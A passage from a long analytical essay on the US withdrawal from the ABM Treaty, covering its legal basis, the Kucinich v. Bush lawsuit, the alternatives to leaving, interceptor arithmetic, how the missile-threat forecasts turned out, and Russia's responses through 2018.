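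The State Department referred to both developments as "these events", which made the missile threat seem more urgent and September 11 seem more relevant to missile defense. Linking them is justified only if the attack revealed something about the states that were building missiles. A defender of the note could argue that it did. The ABM Treaty left Americans dependent on deterrence, which does not work against hijackers who expect to die. If the leaders of Iraq or North Korea were as indifferent to retaliation, the United States would need a defense against them.

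Unlike al-Qaeda, the leaders of hostile states such as Iraq had countries to lose. Bush himself had argued in May 2001 that hostile governments wanted missiles for blackmail, and a government that practices blackmail normally hopes to survive it. The September 11 attacks, though strong evidence of al-Qaeda's intentions, were therefore weak evidence of Saddam Hussein's.

The note's defenders have a better answer to the complaint that the missile threat was only a forecast. The programs already existed, and North Korea had sent a Taepodong-1 over Japan in 1998. A defense also takes years to build, so a party that could leave only after an enemy had deployed an ICBM would be unprotected during the years when the threat was most likely to be used against it. This is sensible as policy, and "jeopardized" can be read to cover a threat that is still developing. But read this way, the clause restricts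 very little, because a government can nearly always point to some foreign weapons program that may become dangerous later.

Article XV let the United States choose between these readings. The Congressional Research Service found that the article's "supreme interests" language was fairly standard in arms control agreements but uncommon in other treaties. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but did not challenge its legality, and even Biden saw little practical use in the legal objection.

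The critics therefore focused more on the precedent the United States was setting. At the Arms Control Association's press conference, Joseph Cirincione said that it would be the first country since the Second World War to withdraw from a major international security agreement. He asked why Iran or Iraq could not leave a treaty they found inconvenient if the most powerful country could. Defenders of the withdrawal usually reply that the United States followed the exit procedure both parties had accepted in 1972. That answers the charge of breaking the treaty, but it doesn't address Cirincione's worry that other governments would find the procedure just as easy to follow.

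The Bush administration preferred an even easier exit than the ABM Treaty allowed. On May 24, 2002, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which required each country to cut its strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Either country could leave on three months' notice, without citing extraordinary events or giving any other reason. The administration told the Senate that this would give each country more flexibility to respond to unforeseen events.

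### Why the note did not declare the treaty obsolete

In both speeches Bush came close to arguing that the treaty had expired with the Cold War. International law has a doctrine for such cases, fundamental change of circumstances, which Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines narrowly. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been essential to their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform.

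The State Department did not explain why it avoided this doctrine, but Article XV was simpler to use. It required only an American decision, a statement and a six-month wait, whereas Russia could have disputed a claim of changed circumstances point by point. The claim would also have been hard to prove. The end of Soviet hostility had weakened the reason for the treaty, but the obligation not to build a nationwide defense was the same in 2001 as in 1972.

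The United States could have argued, more drastically, that the treaty lapsed when the Soviet Union, its only other party, dissolved in 1991. That would have contradicted ten years of American conduct. Clinton's negotiators had offered Russia amendments to a treaty that both governments treated as binding, and on the day of the notice Fleischer called Russia the successor to the original signatory. The argument might also have cast doubt on other Soviet-era arms agreements that the United States wanted Russia to keep observing.

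The United States sent the same withdrawal note to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The last three had signed a memorandum in 1997 accepting the treaty's terms, but it never took effect, so their status was uncertain. By notifying all four governments, the United States avoided having to decide who had inherited the treaty, since the withdrawal would be valid whichever of them counted as parties.

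### *Kucinich v. Bush*

The only lawsuit over the withdrawal was about who could make the decision for the United States. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to a treaty but sets no procedure for ending one. On June 6, 2002, Representative Dennis Kucinich offered a resolution in the House calling on Bush to seek Congress's approval. The Speaker ruled that the House could not consider it at that time, and members voted 254 to 169 to set aside an appeal against his ruling.

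Kucinich and other House members sued five days later, two days before the withdrawal took effect. They argued that a treaty, like a statute, is part of the supreme law of the land, and that a president cannot cancel one alone, just as he cannot repeal an act of Congress. They said Bush needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses. The government replied that the Constitution gave the president power over foreign relations and that the courts should not hear the case.

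On December 30, 2002, John Bates, a federal district judge in Washington, dismissed the suit, *Kucinich v. Bush*, without deciding the constitutional question. He wrote that the 32 members had no standing to sue because any injury was to Congress as an institution and not to them personally. He relied on *Raines v. Byrd*, a 1997 decision in which the Supreme Court ruled that members of Congress lacked standing to challenge the president's power to cancel individual items of spending. Neither the House nor Congress, as a body, had authorized the suit or objected to the withdrawal. Bates added that Congress could resist by refusing to fund missile defenses, blocking the president's nominees or, as a last resort, impeaching him.

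Bates also held that the dispute was a political question, one the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. He relied on *Goldwater v. Carter*, a suit members of Congress brought after President Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan. The Supreme Court ordered that suit dismissed in 1979, but only four of the nine justices called it a political question. Bates acknowledged that their opinion did not bind him but found it persuasive. He added that Russia might already have acted on the American notice, and that a court ruling a year later that the notice was invalid would embarrass the country.

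Either party could end the Taiwan treaty on a year's notice, and the appeals court in *Goldwater* had stressed that this right came "without conditions". Article XV of the ABM Treaty did set conditions, a difference that might have mattered. But the House members based their case on Congress's role, and Bates did not consider whether September 11 or the missile programs met those conditions. In a footnote, he also set aside the question of whether the Soviet collapse had ended the ABM Treaty.

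The members decided in January 2003 not to appeal, the Arms Control Association reported.

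## Did the threat from smaller states require leaving?

The ABM Treaty banned any nationwide defense, and Russia had refused to amend it in 2000, so Bush faced a real legal obstacle. His officials' motive is harder to determine. There is good evidence that they would have accepted a treaty that allowed the defense they said they needed, but also that they saw the North Korean threat as an opportunity to drop a treaty they disliked on other grounds.

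### The threat as Clinton's officials saw it

Clinton's officials wanted to keep the treaty but accepted much of the threat assessment. Strobe Talbott, Clinton's deputy secretary of state, led the talks with Russia and describes them in *Unfinished Business*, an excerpt from his memoir published by the Arms Control Association. He saw "nothing abstract" about the danger from missiles in smaller states, since an Iraqi Scud had killed 28 American soldiers in the Gulf War. He thought the United States would need some defense sooner or later. At the Moscow summit in June 2000, Putin suggested concentrating on threats thirty years ahead. Clinton interrupted to say that he had to focus on threats "a lot sooner than that".

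The Clinton administration's plan was also bigger than the Alaskan site it asked Russia to accept. The version Clinton's national security adviser presented in August 1999 included a second site, probably in North Dakota, and 250 interceptors in all, to be completed between 2005 and 2010. The administration meant to negotiate the first site immediately and the second a few years later.

This is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence that a reasonable official could believe in the threat. Congress was pressing Clinton hard, and Talbott admits that the plan needed enough political support to hold off its Republican critics. He was less alarmed than they were about North Korea's intentions. He thought North Korea had launched its rocket in 1998 largely to get more aid from the United States and Japan. In July 2000 its leader, Kim Jong-il, told Putin that he might suspend the missile program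 if other countries helped put North Korean satellites into orbit. Talbott found the proposal vague but intriguing, since it suggested that North Korea might be willing to bargain away its missiles.

### The tests that the treaty blocked

Bush's officials said that the treaty was already holding up their work. On October 25, 2001, Rumsfeld announced that the Pentagon had dropped plans to track missiles with radars on Navy ships and a radar in California. Boese's *Pentagon Puts Off Missile Defense Testing, Citing ABM Treaty* explains that the treaty banned tests of sea-based components and allowed a radar to take part in testing only if its owner had designated it for that purpose. Rumsfeld said that the program had been bound to "bump up against" the treaty eventually and that this had now happened.

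The Carnegie Endowment's *Missile Test Charade* (2001) disputed Rumsfeld's claim almost at once. Three weeks before he spoke, a Pentagon spokesman had already postponed the main test because the interceptor's hardware and software needed more work on the ground. The ship's radar was only going to observe the test, not guide the interceptor, and a Pentagon report that March had found its range too short for intercepting strategic missiles. In June officials had told the Senate that they planned no test in the next year that would violate the treaty. By July they had added the ship's radar and a new test site in Alaska, and many experts suspected they did this to force a decision on the treaty.

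Some of this has an innocent explanation. The Pentagon had told its planners to ignore the treaty when designing tests, so engineers would eventually propose something illegal without intending to provoke anyone. The Alaskan test site, with five new silos, was also a real step toward a working defense. But Senators Levin and Biden said that the treaty did not yet constrain any test the program needed, and the radar episode supports their claim. The administration had a stronger argument based on Article I, which prohibited the United States from deploying the resulting defense however well the tests went.

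### Officials who wanted to leave anyway

In June 2012, ten years after the withdrawal took effect, several of the officials behind it celebrated the anniversary at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington. Haislmaier and Holmes (2013) published their talks as *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*. Robert Joseph, who had handled the issue on Bush's National Security Council staff, recalled that within days of the January 2001 inauguration the White House sent every embassy new talking points that called the treaty a relic of the Cold War. In June 2001, also before the September 11 attacks, Rumsfeld told a House committee that the treaty was not, and to his knowledge never had been, the cornerstone of strategic stability (Porth 2001, *Rumsfeld Disavows ABM Treaty As Cornerstone of Strategic Stability*).

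Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief under Rumsfeld, was the most candid of the speakers. As a private lawyer in the 1990s, he had represented some 40 members of Congress in a lawsuit claiming that the treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved. At the Heritage event, he said that the case for the treaty had been dubious even during the Cold War, and that it was easy to see the "political utility" of Bush's argument that the end of the Cold War had made it obsolete. He said the Pentagon's real reason for rejecting mutual vulnerability was the same as Reagan's, although "we didn't tend to highlight it at the time". Reagan had thought it wrong to rely on a threat of retaliation to keep Americans safe, and he had wanted to stop Soviet missiles.

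Joseph was disappointed that the Obama administration had apparently accepted that Americans must remain vulnerable to Russian missiles. Officials who thought this way would have found the treaty unacceptable even if North Korea had no missiles.

These were allies congratulating one another on a long campaign, and people in that position tend to remember their purpose as clearer than it was. Their old dislike of the treaty also doesn't prove that their fear of North Korea was insincere. By mid-February 2001, according to Joseph, Bush had signed internal guidance that made defense against a *small-scale* missile attack central to American strategy, which matches what he said in public that May. The terrorist argument looks much more like a pretext, since Bush added it to a case he had already made without it.

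The administration was also divided. In the spring of 2001, John Rood asked Joseph, whom he worked for, what Bush had meant by moving "beyond" the treaty, and Joseph answered that they still had to define it. It could mean amending the treaty, leaving in phases or leaving outright. Secretary of State Powell wanted to change only the provisions that the missile defense program actually conflicted with, and to delay even those changes as long as possible.

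### Amending the treaty

Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, asked for a paper on what an amended treaty would have to allow. Joseph and Rood worried that she was coming to share Powell's view. Rood went through the treaty article by article, looking, he said, for the fewest changes that would allow the program to proceed. Article I would have to permit a defense of national territory instead of prohibiting it. Article IX would have to permit transfers to allies, and Article VI would have to let other weapons be given the ability to stop strategic missiles. Changing these few words would have reversed the treaty's meaning. Rice read the paper and, to Rood's knowledge, never spoke of amending the treaty again.

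Rood's reasoning is sound if one accepts his starting point, the whole program the administration had in mind. Using ships, aircraft and foreign bases to shield all 50 states would have been the opposite of what the ABM Treaty intended. But a defense against North Korea did not obviously require all of this. Clinton had asked for one site in Alaska and a radar. An amendment of that kind would have kept a limit on the number of interceptors, which was the part of the treaty that protected Russia.

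The United States had 30 interceptors in its national system by 2012 and has had 44 since 2017, 40 of them in Alaska and four in California. The treaty allowed 100. The small number suggests that Bush was sincere about the threat from smaller states, because a country trying to disarm Russia would not have stopped at 44. But it also weakens the case for leaving, since an amended treaty could have kept the limit of 100 and allowed all 44 interceptors by changing where they could be placed. The treaty would have needed further changes to allow the sensors. Rood listed a radar at sea and others in Japan and Turkey that the original text would have forbidden.

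Rumsfeld had a different objection to amendment, that it would never end. He compared Clinton's step-by-step approach to "cutting off the tail of a dog an inch at a time", and Clinton's plan for a second site supports Rumsfeld's point. The Russians saw no point in conceding one change only to be asked for the next. In 2000 they told the Americans that the only way to preserve the treaty was to leave every word and punctuation mark alone. Talbott thought they were partly waiting for the election. They expected Al Gore, Clinton's vice president, to offer a deal or a delay if he won, and they knew that Bush would not consider himself bound by anything Clinton had signed.

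By late 2001 Russia had probably softened its position, if Putin meant what he said about being ready to modify the treaty. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Killing the ABM Treaty* that Bush had the leverage Clinton lacked, both with Putin and with Republicans in Congress. That is plausible, because Bush could credibly threaten to leave, and many Republican senators who would have voted down a Clinton treaty on principle might have followed a president of their own party. But Bush's officials mostly pressed for a joint exit, so nobody found out whether he could have secured a modified treaty.

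### Testing by agreement

Bush made one offer to stay in the treaty, in a call with Putin on November 8, 2001. The National Security Archive (2025) announced in December 2025 that a lawsuit had led to the release of the two presidents' conversations, including this one. According to the White House's *Telcon with President Putin of Russia* (2001), Bush said that if Russia agreed that the United States would test "freely and without any restrictions", the Americans would share information and stay in the treaty "for a period of time". Otherwise he would withdraw, continue talking during the six months' notice, and then begin testing.

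Putin replied that he would think about it, that the treaty should allow for "needed flexibility", and that he had nuances to discuss in person. So his later complaint that the Americans would discuss only a joint exit was not quite accurate. Fox News reported at the time that Rumsfeld, too, had just said on his way to Moscow that the United States would deploy a missile defense and could do so "with the treaty still in place".

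The offer gave Putin little, however. He would have had to approve in advance tests that Article V banned, and in return the treaty would have lasted only until Bush chose to withdraw. The tests would have brought the Americans closer to a system they could deploy. Powell had persuaded his colleagues to brief General Yuri Baluyevsky, the deputy chief of the Russian general staff, hoping that Russia would declare the planned activities compatible with the treaty. Baluyevsky answered that they would clearly violate it and that Russia expected the United States to comply for as long as it remained a party. Rood, who wanted the United States to leave the treaty, considered that briefing a close call.

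Bush and Putin met in Washington and Texas the following week without settling the question. Rice said on November 15 that "one way or another" the United States would have to get out of the treaty's constraints (White House, *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Dr. Condoleezza Rice*, 2001). Bush gave notice of withdrawal four weeks later.

### Joint defenses, and interceptors near North Korea

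In June 2000 Putin had told Clinton that their countries could meet the new threats jointly or separately, and he proposed working together on defenses against shorter-range missiles. Such defenses would have stayed within the treaty, but they would have protected Moscow, Berlin or Tokyo better than Seattle, which North Korea could hit only with a much faster ICBM. Talbott's negotiators had also made offers, including shared early-warning data and interceptor technology, but they meant these to win Russian consent to the Alaskan site, not to replace it.

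The United States and Russia also had little trust to build on. The Russians had seen the 1992 talks on a joint defense largely as a favor to George H. W. Bush, who was dealing with restless Republicans, and they were happy to let the subject drop when Clinton took office.

A more ingenious idea was to put the interceptors close to North Korea, on ships or on Russian soil near Vladivostok, and hit a missile while its engines were still burning. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had sat on the Rumsfeld Commission, was its best-known advocate. At that stage a rocket is bright and fragile, and it has not yet released any decoys. Placing the interceptors there could also reassure Russia and China in a way that promises about the number of interceptors could not, because most of their ICBMs were too far inland for an interceptor off the Korean coast to reach them before their engines burned out.

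The boost phase lasts only a few minutes, which made the idea hard to carry out. An interceptor has to be very fast and very close to the launch site, and its crew has almost no time to decide whether the rocket is a weapon or a satellite launcher. The Carnegie Endowment thought that a ship-based version would require an entirely new interceptor, possibly too big for the ships. The Pentagon later worked for years on a fast boost-phase interceptor and on a laser carried by a Boeing 747, then canceled both. Iran is also much larger than North Korea, so interceptors outside its borders might not reach a missile launched from the interior in time.

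The treaty banned interceptors at sea and abroad, so Russia would still have had to agree to an amendment, though one it had less reason to fear.

### What 44 interceptors can stop

Clinton's negotiators based their assurances to Russia on what Talbott calls simple arithmetic. The United States would have 100 interceptors, and Russia would keep a thousand or more warheads under any arms agreement Talbott could imagine.

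The calculation can be repeated for the system that exists. Because interceptors often miss, a common assumption is that the United States would fire four at each warhead. If each has an even chance of hitting, and the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss is one in sixteen, so the defense stops the warhead about 94% of the time. At four apiece, 44 interceptors can engage 11 warheads:

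44 ÷ 4 = 11

New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range forces, allowed Russia 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. Eleven warheads are 0.7% of that limit. In 2001, China had about 20 ICBMs able to reach the United States, each with one warhead, so 11 warheads were 55% of that force. The comparison mixes dates, since the United States did not have 44 interceptors until 2017, but it shows why the same system could alarm China even if it looked trivial to Russia.

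The Russians disputed only the number of warheads used in this calculation. They counted just those that would survive an American first strike. Russian officials told Talbott that the United States could destroy nine-tenths of their force with nuclear and precision conventional weapons. That would leave about a hundred warheads, which they thought the defense might be able to shoot down. The table shows the share of each force that the defense could engage if it used four interceptors per warhead.

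| Warheads facing the defense | 44 interceptors (present system) | 100 (Clinton's first phase) | 250 (Clinton's full plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1,550, before any strike | 0.7% | 1.6% | 4% |
| Russia, 155, after losing nine-tenths | 7% | 16% | 40% |
| Russia, 100, the worst case of 2000 | 11% | 25% | 62% |
| China, 20, before any strike | 55% | all | all |
| China, 10, after losing half | all | all | all |

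Russia's claim was exaggerated as applied to the proposed system. Even in Russia's worst case, the present system would leave 89 warheads untouched, enough to devastate the largest American cities. Clinton's hundred interceptors could have stopped a hundred surviving warheads only if the United States fired one at each and never missed.

The Russian fear was less exaggerated for the system that might follow. Talbott writes that the Russians most feared the network of radars and space sensors that would come with the first interceptors, the kind of "base" that Article I had banned. With that network in place, the United States could add interceptors quickly, and 400 would be enough to engage all hundred survivors.

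In the end Moscow seems to have accepted the American figures for the near term. In a statement collected by the Acronym Institute, an American official who had met Putin that week said the Russians believed they were safe because of the size and quality of their offensive forces and what they understood of the American plans. They could hold that view only while those plans stayed the same.

The arithmetic is less reassuring about whether the defense could stop a North Korean attack. In February 2023 North Korea paraded roughly a dozen ICBMs through Pyongyang. Suppose it fired 11 warheads and the United States used all 44 interceptors, four at each warhead. With a 94% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all 11 is about half. Even that estimate generously assumes that interceptors fail independently, when a decoy or design fault that defeats one will probably defeat the other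 three.

### How the forecasts turned out

North Korea built the missile Bush warned about, but it took longer than almost everyone in Washington expected. The Taepodong-2, which analysts in 1999 thought would probably fly that year, first flew in July 2006 and failed within a minute. North Korea tested its first ICBM on July 4, 2017, nearly 19 years after the Rumsfeld Commission reported and more than 15 years after Bush gave notice. It has since flown larger ones, including solid-fueled missiles that crews can launch with less warning. It has fired them almost straight up to land in nearby waters, which leaves some doubt about whether a warhead would survive re-entry on a normal path to the United States.

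| | The warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | ICBM about 5 years after a decision (1998); an ICBM threat "most likely" by 2015 (1999) | First ICBM test in July 2017 |
| Iran | About 5 years after a decision (1998); could test in the late 2000s with Russian help (1999) | No ICBM test by 2025 |
| Iraq | 10 years after a decision (1998); could test in the late 2000s with foreign help (1999) | No ICBM; the United States invaded in 2003 |

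By 2025 Iran had missiles with a range of about 2,000 km, which can reach Israel but not most of Europe. It had also put small satellites into orbit, and so had much of the technology for a longer-range missile. That May the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran could have a usable ICBM by 2035 if it decided to build one. Libya, which Rumsfeld had also named, gave up its weapons programs in 2003 after talks in which Robert Joseph took part.

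The much-mocked 1995 Estimate, which predicted no new missile threat to the 48 contiguous states before 2010, was therefore right about the date. The Arms Control Association called the Rumsfeld Commission "spectacularly wrong." That is fair to anyone who read the commission's five years as a prediction, but the five years started from a decision to acquire such a missile, which Iran may never have made. Putin erred in the opposite direction. Boese reported that he told the *Financial Times* in December 2001 that neither terrorists nor rogue states had strategic missiles or were ever likely to have them. He has been right about terrorists so far but was wrong about North Korea.

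The later timeline weakens the claim that the danger in 2001 left no time for a serious attempt to amend the treaty. The United States put its first interceptor into a silo in Alaska in July 2004, 31 months after giving notice of withdrawal. If it had waited to give notice until the Taepodong-2 first flew in July 2006, and then worked at the same pace, it would have had interceptors in the ground by early 2009, eight years before North Korea tested an ICBM. Bush could not have known he had that much time, and a wrong guess could have led to the loss of a city. The pace also depended on earlier research, most of which the treaty allowed.

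The hurry also reduced the system's quality. The national system has hit its target in about 12 of some 20 intercept tests since 1999, under conditions the testers knew in advance, and its first test against an ICBM-range target came only in May 2017. By the mid-2010s it had cost roughly $40 billion. Krepon concludes that the United States still has no effective national missile defense, and that the most promising interceptors against North Korea are improved versions of Clinton-era theater defenses. He thinks an amended treaty could have permitted these interceptors.

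### From a limited defense to Golden Dome

For many years the mission stayed roughly what Bush had said it was. When he ordered deployment in December 2002, the stated purpose was still protection from small attacks. Plans for the system extended to new countries before its purpose broadened. By 2007 Bush was planning to put ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to counter Iranian missiles. He told Putin that year that he had not realized how harshly Russia would react. "That's my fault", he said, according to the National Security Archive.

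The 1999 law had committed the country to a defense against limited missile attack. In December 2016, Congress replaced it with a policy that dropped the word "limited". Even then, official strategy relied on nuclear retaliation to deter Russia and China and reserved missile defense for threats from smaller states.

President Donald Trump dropped that distinction in January 2025. He ordered a shield, first called the Iron Dome for America and now Golden Dome, against attack by any adversary, including "peer" adversaries, meaning powers as strong as Russia and China. Lamb and Grego, two physicists who oppose the project, describe its scope in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026). Interceptors on land, at sea and in space would defend against cruise missiles, hypersonic weapons, aircraft and drones as well as ICBMs. The order also calls for further work on destroying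 an enemy's missiles before launch. The Russians described this combination of first strike and shield to Talbott in 2000.

Powell may still have been sincere in 2001 when he spoke of stopping "a couple of missiles". Twenty-three years and three other presidents separated the notice from Trump's order, and Russia and China had built new weapons in the meantime. But McNamara had foreseen the pressure to expand a thin defense as early as 1967, and a treaty partner has to plan for later governments as well as the one giving the assurances. After the United States left, no agreed limit prevented it from expanding a defense against North Korea into one against missiles from any country.

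Missile defense still faces physical limits. Engaging the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed Russia would take 6,200 interceptors at four per warhead, about 140 times as many as the United States has. Lamb and Grego see no prospect of an effective shield against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future, and they estimate that one that looked even remotely effective on paper would cost hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars.

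## How did Russia respond?

Russia reacted mildly at first. In 2001 and 2002 Putin criticized the withdrawal, signed a new treaty with Bush and renounced an older one that had never taken effect. Russia's response hardened from 2007, when it began treating planned American interceptors in Europe as a threat. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as his answer to the American withdrawal.

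### Putin's statement of December 13

Putin replied to the American notice the same day on national television. In the address, *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), he called the decision a mistake but said it "does not threaten Russia's national security". He accepted that the treaty gave each party the right to leave. To avoid a "legal vacuum", he wanted both countries to commit formally to cutting their strategic warheads to between 1,500 and 2,200 each.

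Before the United States withdrew, Russian officials had threatened a much harsher response. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense*, Putin told a German newspaper in June 2000 that scrapping the ABM Treaty would force Russia to look for a way out of its other arms agreements. These included the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The commander of Russia's missile forces called American troops in Europe "an extremely worthy target" for new missiles of that kind. Russia carried out none of these threats after the US withdrawal.

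Putin explained Russia's calm response by saying that the country had long had an effective way of penetrating missile defenses. Marshal Igor Sergeyev, a former defense minister who advised him, said the withdrawal would create no military problems for 10 to 15 years. Russian officials also doubted that the United States would deploy anything soon, and the Arms Control Association thought this might partly explain their calm. In June 2002 Defense Minister Sergei Ivanov said there was no need to retaliate because the American system existed "in virtual space, not in reality" (Bellona, 2002).

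Russia had little capacity to retaliate against the withdrawal. It had 360 aging SS-25 missiles, each with one warhead, and was building fewer than ten of their successors a year. At that rate, replacing them all would have taken more than 36 years. Its largest missiles, the ten-warhead SS-18s, came from a factory in Ukraine that no longer made ICBMs for Russia. The Congressional Research Service expected the warheads on Russian ICBMs to fall from more than 3,500 to fewer than 1,000 by 2010, even if Russia put three on each new missile. Russia therefore had more to gain from limiting the US arsenal than from starting an arms race.

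Putin hoped for a better relationship with the United States. He had been the first foreign leader to call Bush after the September 11 attacks, and he had accepted American use of bases in former Soviet republics. Many in Moscow expected something in return, including a larger voice in NATO. The Christian Science Monitor's *US arms move could spark political fallout for Putin* quotes Sergei Kolmakov, a Russian analyst, who thought the withdrawal would make it much harder for Putin to defend his pro-Western policy at home. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin takes high road over ABM pact withdrawal* contrasts Russian commentators' complaints with Putin's remarks, which avoided such criticism.

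Putin's assurance alone proves little, because a leader who lacks the means to respond has a strong reason to say that no response is necessary. But the small size of the planned American defense supported his claim, and Sergeyev's estimate suggests that Russian officials thought their country would be safe for about the next decade.

### The Moscow Treaty

Putin got his formal commitment in the Moscow Treaty of May 2002, which limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads. According to *Nuclear Arms Control* (Woolf 2003), Russia had wanted the treaty to include definitions, counting rules and procedures for eliminating weapons, as the START treaties of the 1990s had, and a statement that American missile defenses would not undermine Russian forces.

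The 2002 Moscow Treaty did not give Russia the terms it had sought. The treaty has five short articles and does not define a warhead. The United States counted only warheads on missiles in their launchers and at bomber bases, and could put the rest in storage. Each country chose its own mix of weapons. The limit applied only from December 31, 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. The two governments relied on START I for inspections, and that treaty was to last until December 2009. The State Department told the Senate that nothing in the Moscow Treaty's preamble restricted defensive programs.

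Bush and Putin dealt with missile defense in a separate, nonbinding declaration. They promised to exchange information, let each other's officials watch tests, and open a joint center for early-warning data, though the center never opened.

Bush had said he would make the American cuts even if Russia did not, so he conceded little. A Russian military weekly, quoted by the STAR Site (2002), was a little harsh in concluding that Moscow had suffered a "shutout in this match". Russia could not have prevented the withdrawal, and it did secure a legally binding limit on American warheads while its own force was shrinking. But it had no assurance about future American defenses.

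### What Russia kept by dropping START II

On June 14, 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia renounced START II. That treaty, signed in 1993, would have limited each country to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned ICBMs that carry more than one warhead. An attacker can use one or two warheads to destroy ten in a single silo, so these missiles are tempting targets, and their owner has a reason to fire them early in a crisis.

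START II never took effect. The US Senate approved it in 1996 but never approved the 1997 demarcation agreements, a condition the Russian parliament set in 2000. Some summaries give the impression that the treaty was in force. NTI's *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions (START II)*, for example, refers to Russia's "withdrawal" and describes the treaty as "no longer in effect".

In a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002), the Russian Foreign Ministry noted the "absence of any prerequisites" for START II to enter into force. A country that has signed a treaty must normally avoid defeating its purpose while waiting for it to take effect, but Russia declared itself free of that duty.

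Russia's declaration that it was no longer bound by START II was mostly symbolic as retaliation, and Sergei Ivanov denied that it was retaliation at all. But it let Russia keep its old missiles in service for longer. Under START II, Russia would have had to scrap its SS-18 ICBMs and cut its SS-19s from six warheads to one each. To match the American force, it would then have had to build many expensive single-warhead missiles, which it could produce only a few at a time. *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese 2002) explains that many Russian politicians had disliked the treaty and came to accept it only as leverage to save the ABM Treaty.

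Russia could also put several warheads on its newest missile, the single-warhead Topol-M, but not immediately, because START I still restricted changes to existing types. When START I expired in December 2009, Russia began deploying Yars, a multiple-warhead missile derived from the Topol-M.

Bush's father had called multiple-warhead missiles "the most destabilizing strategic weapons", but the younger Bush's spokesman said the president was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia arranged its warheads. The US withdrawal removed the one thing Russia had wanted in exchange for accepting START II's ban, though the ban was not in force and might well have stayed in limbo even if the United States had kept the ABM Treaty.

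### Interceptors in Poland, a radar in Azerbaijan

Relations worsened in early 2007, when the United States opened formal talks about its planned interceptors in Poland and radar in the Czech Republic. Iran, the stated reason for both, had no missile that could reach the United States, and the Russians did not believe it would have one soon.

Ten interceptors were no danger to Russia's arsenal of thousands of warheads. But the Russians objected that the United States could add more, that the Czech radar could look into Russia, and that the silos in Poland might one day hold offensive missiles within minutes of Moscow. They had raised much the same objection to Clinton's site in Alaska, but Poland was closer to Moscow and was a new member of NATO.

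At a summit in Germany that June, Putin proposed an alternative. Russia rented a Soviet-built early-warning radar at Gabala in Azerbaijan, just north of Iran, and he offered to share its data if the United States gave up the European sites. He suggested putting any interceptors in Turkey, in Iraq or at sea. In July he added a new radar in southern Russia to the offer.

The Americans were willing to use Gabala to supplement the Czech radar but not to replace it, because Gabala could not guide interceptors. It could detect a launch from Iran early, but it operated at long wavelengths and, unlike the Czech radar, could not track a warhead precisely enough to direct an interceptor to it. RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, an annotated transcript of his 2018 address, comments that Moscow did not expect the offer to succeed. Even if that is true, the offer was a reasonable way to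 test the American explanation. A defense against Iran could have used sites farther from Russia, although finding suitable sites and willing host governments would have taken time.

In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation in a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. In November 2008 its new president, Dmitry Medvedev, threatened to station short-range missiles in Kaliningrad, Russian territory on the Polish border.

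President Barack Obama canceled Bush's plan in September 2009. American intelligence now thought Iran was making faster progress than expected on short- and medium-range missiles, and slower progress on ICBMs. Obama's replacement plan used smaller interceptors, first on ships and later on land in Romania and Poland. The new plan fit the Iranian threat better and worried Russia less, except for a final phase with faster interceptors that might have been able to intercept ICBMs. Obama dropped that phase in 2013.

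The sites in Romania and Poland went ahead, however. In Prague in April 2009, Obama had said that if the Iranian threat were eliminated, the driving force for missile defense in Europe would disappear. In July 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits on its nuclear program, and Russian officials reminded the Americans of his words. The Americans replied that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles, and opened the Romanian site in May 2016. The reply was accurate, and Iran kept building missiles, but Russia was left with no way of knowing what Iran would have to do before the United States considered the threat over.

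Russia later used a third-party argument of its own. In Munich in February 2007, Putin complained that the INF Treaty bound only Russia and the United States, while North Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and others were free to build the missiles it banned. Joseph Cirincione had worried in 2001 that other governments would follow the American example. Putin's complaint supports that concern, although Russia did not give notice of withdrawal. The United States said Russia instead secretly tested and deployed a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 over the missile, and President Trump also cited China, which the treaty had never bound.

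### The statements attached to New START

In April 2010 Obama and Medvedev signed New START. In the preamble they agreed that offensive and defensive weapons were linked, that this link would become more important as arsenals shrank, and that existing defenses did not undermine either side's forces. The treaty banned converting ICBM silos to hold interceptors but did not otherwise limit missile defense.

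Each government then issued its own statement. Russia declared that the treaty could work only if the United States did not build up its missile defenses in number or quality. It said a buildup that threatened Russian nuclear forces would be one of the extraordinary events that justified withdrawal. The United States replied that it would keep improving its defenses against limited attack.

Gerard Smith had given a similar warning in 1972, when he said that the United States might leave the ABM Treaty if talks on offensive weapons failed. Neither warning bound the other party, and neither government acted on the warning it had given. Russia stayed in New START while the United States enlarged its national missile defense system and built the site in Romania. In 2021 the two governments extended New START for five years. When Putin suspended Russian participation in February 2023, he mainly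 blamed American support for Ukraine and promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

### The weapons Putin unveiled in 2018

On March 1, 2018, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, with videos, in his annual address to parliament. He said Russia was creating them in response to the American withdrawal and the missile defenses the United States had built since. He said Russia had tried for 15 years to draw the Americans into serious talks, but "nobody wanted to listen to us. So listen now."

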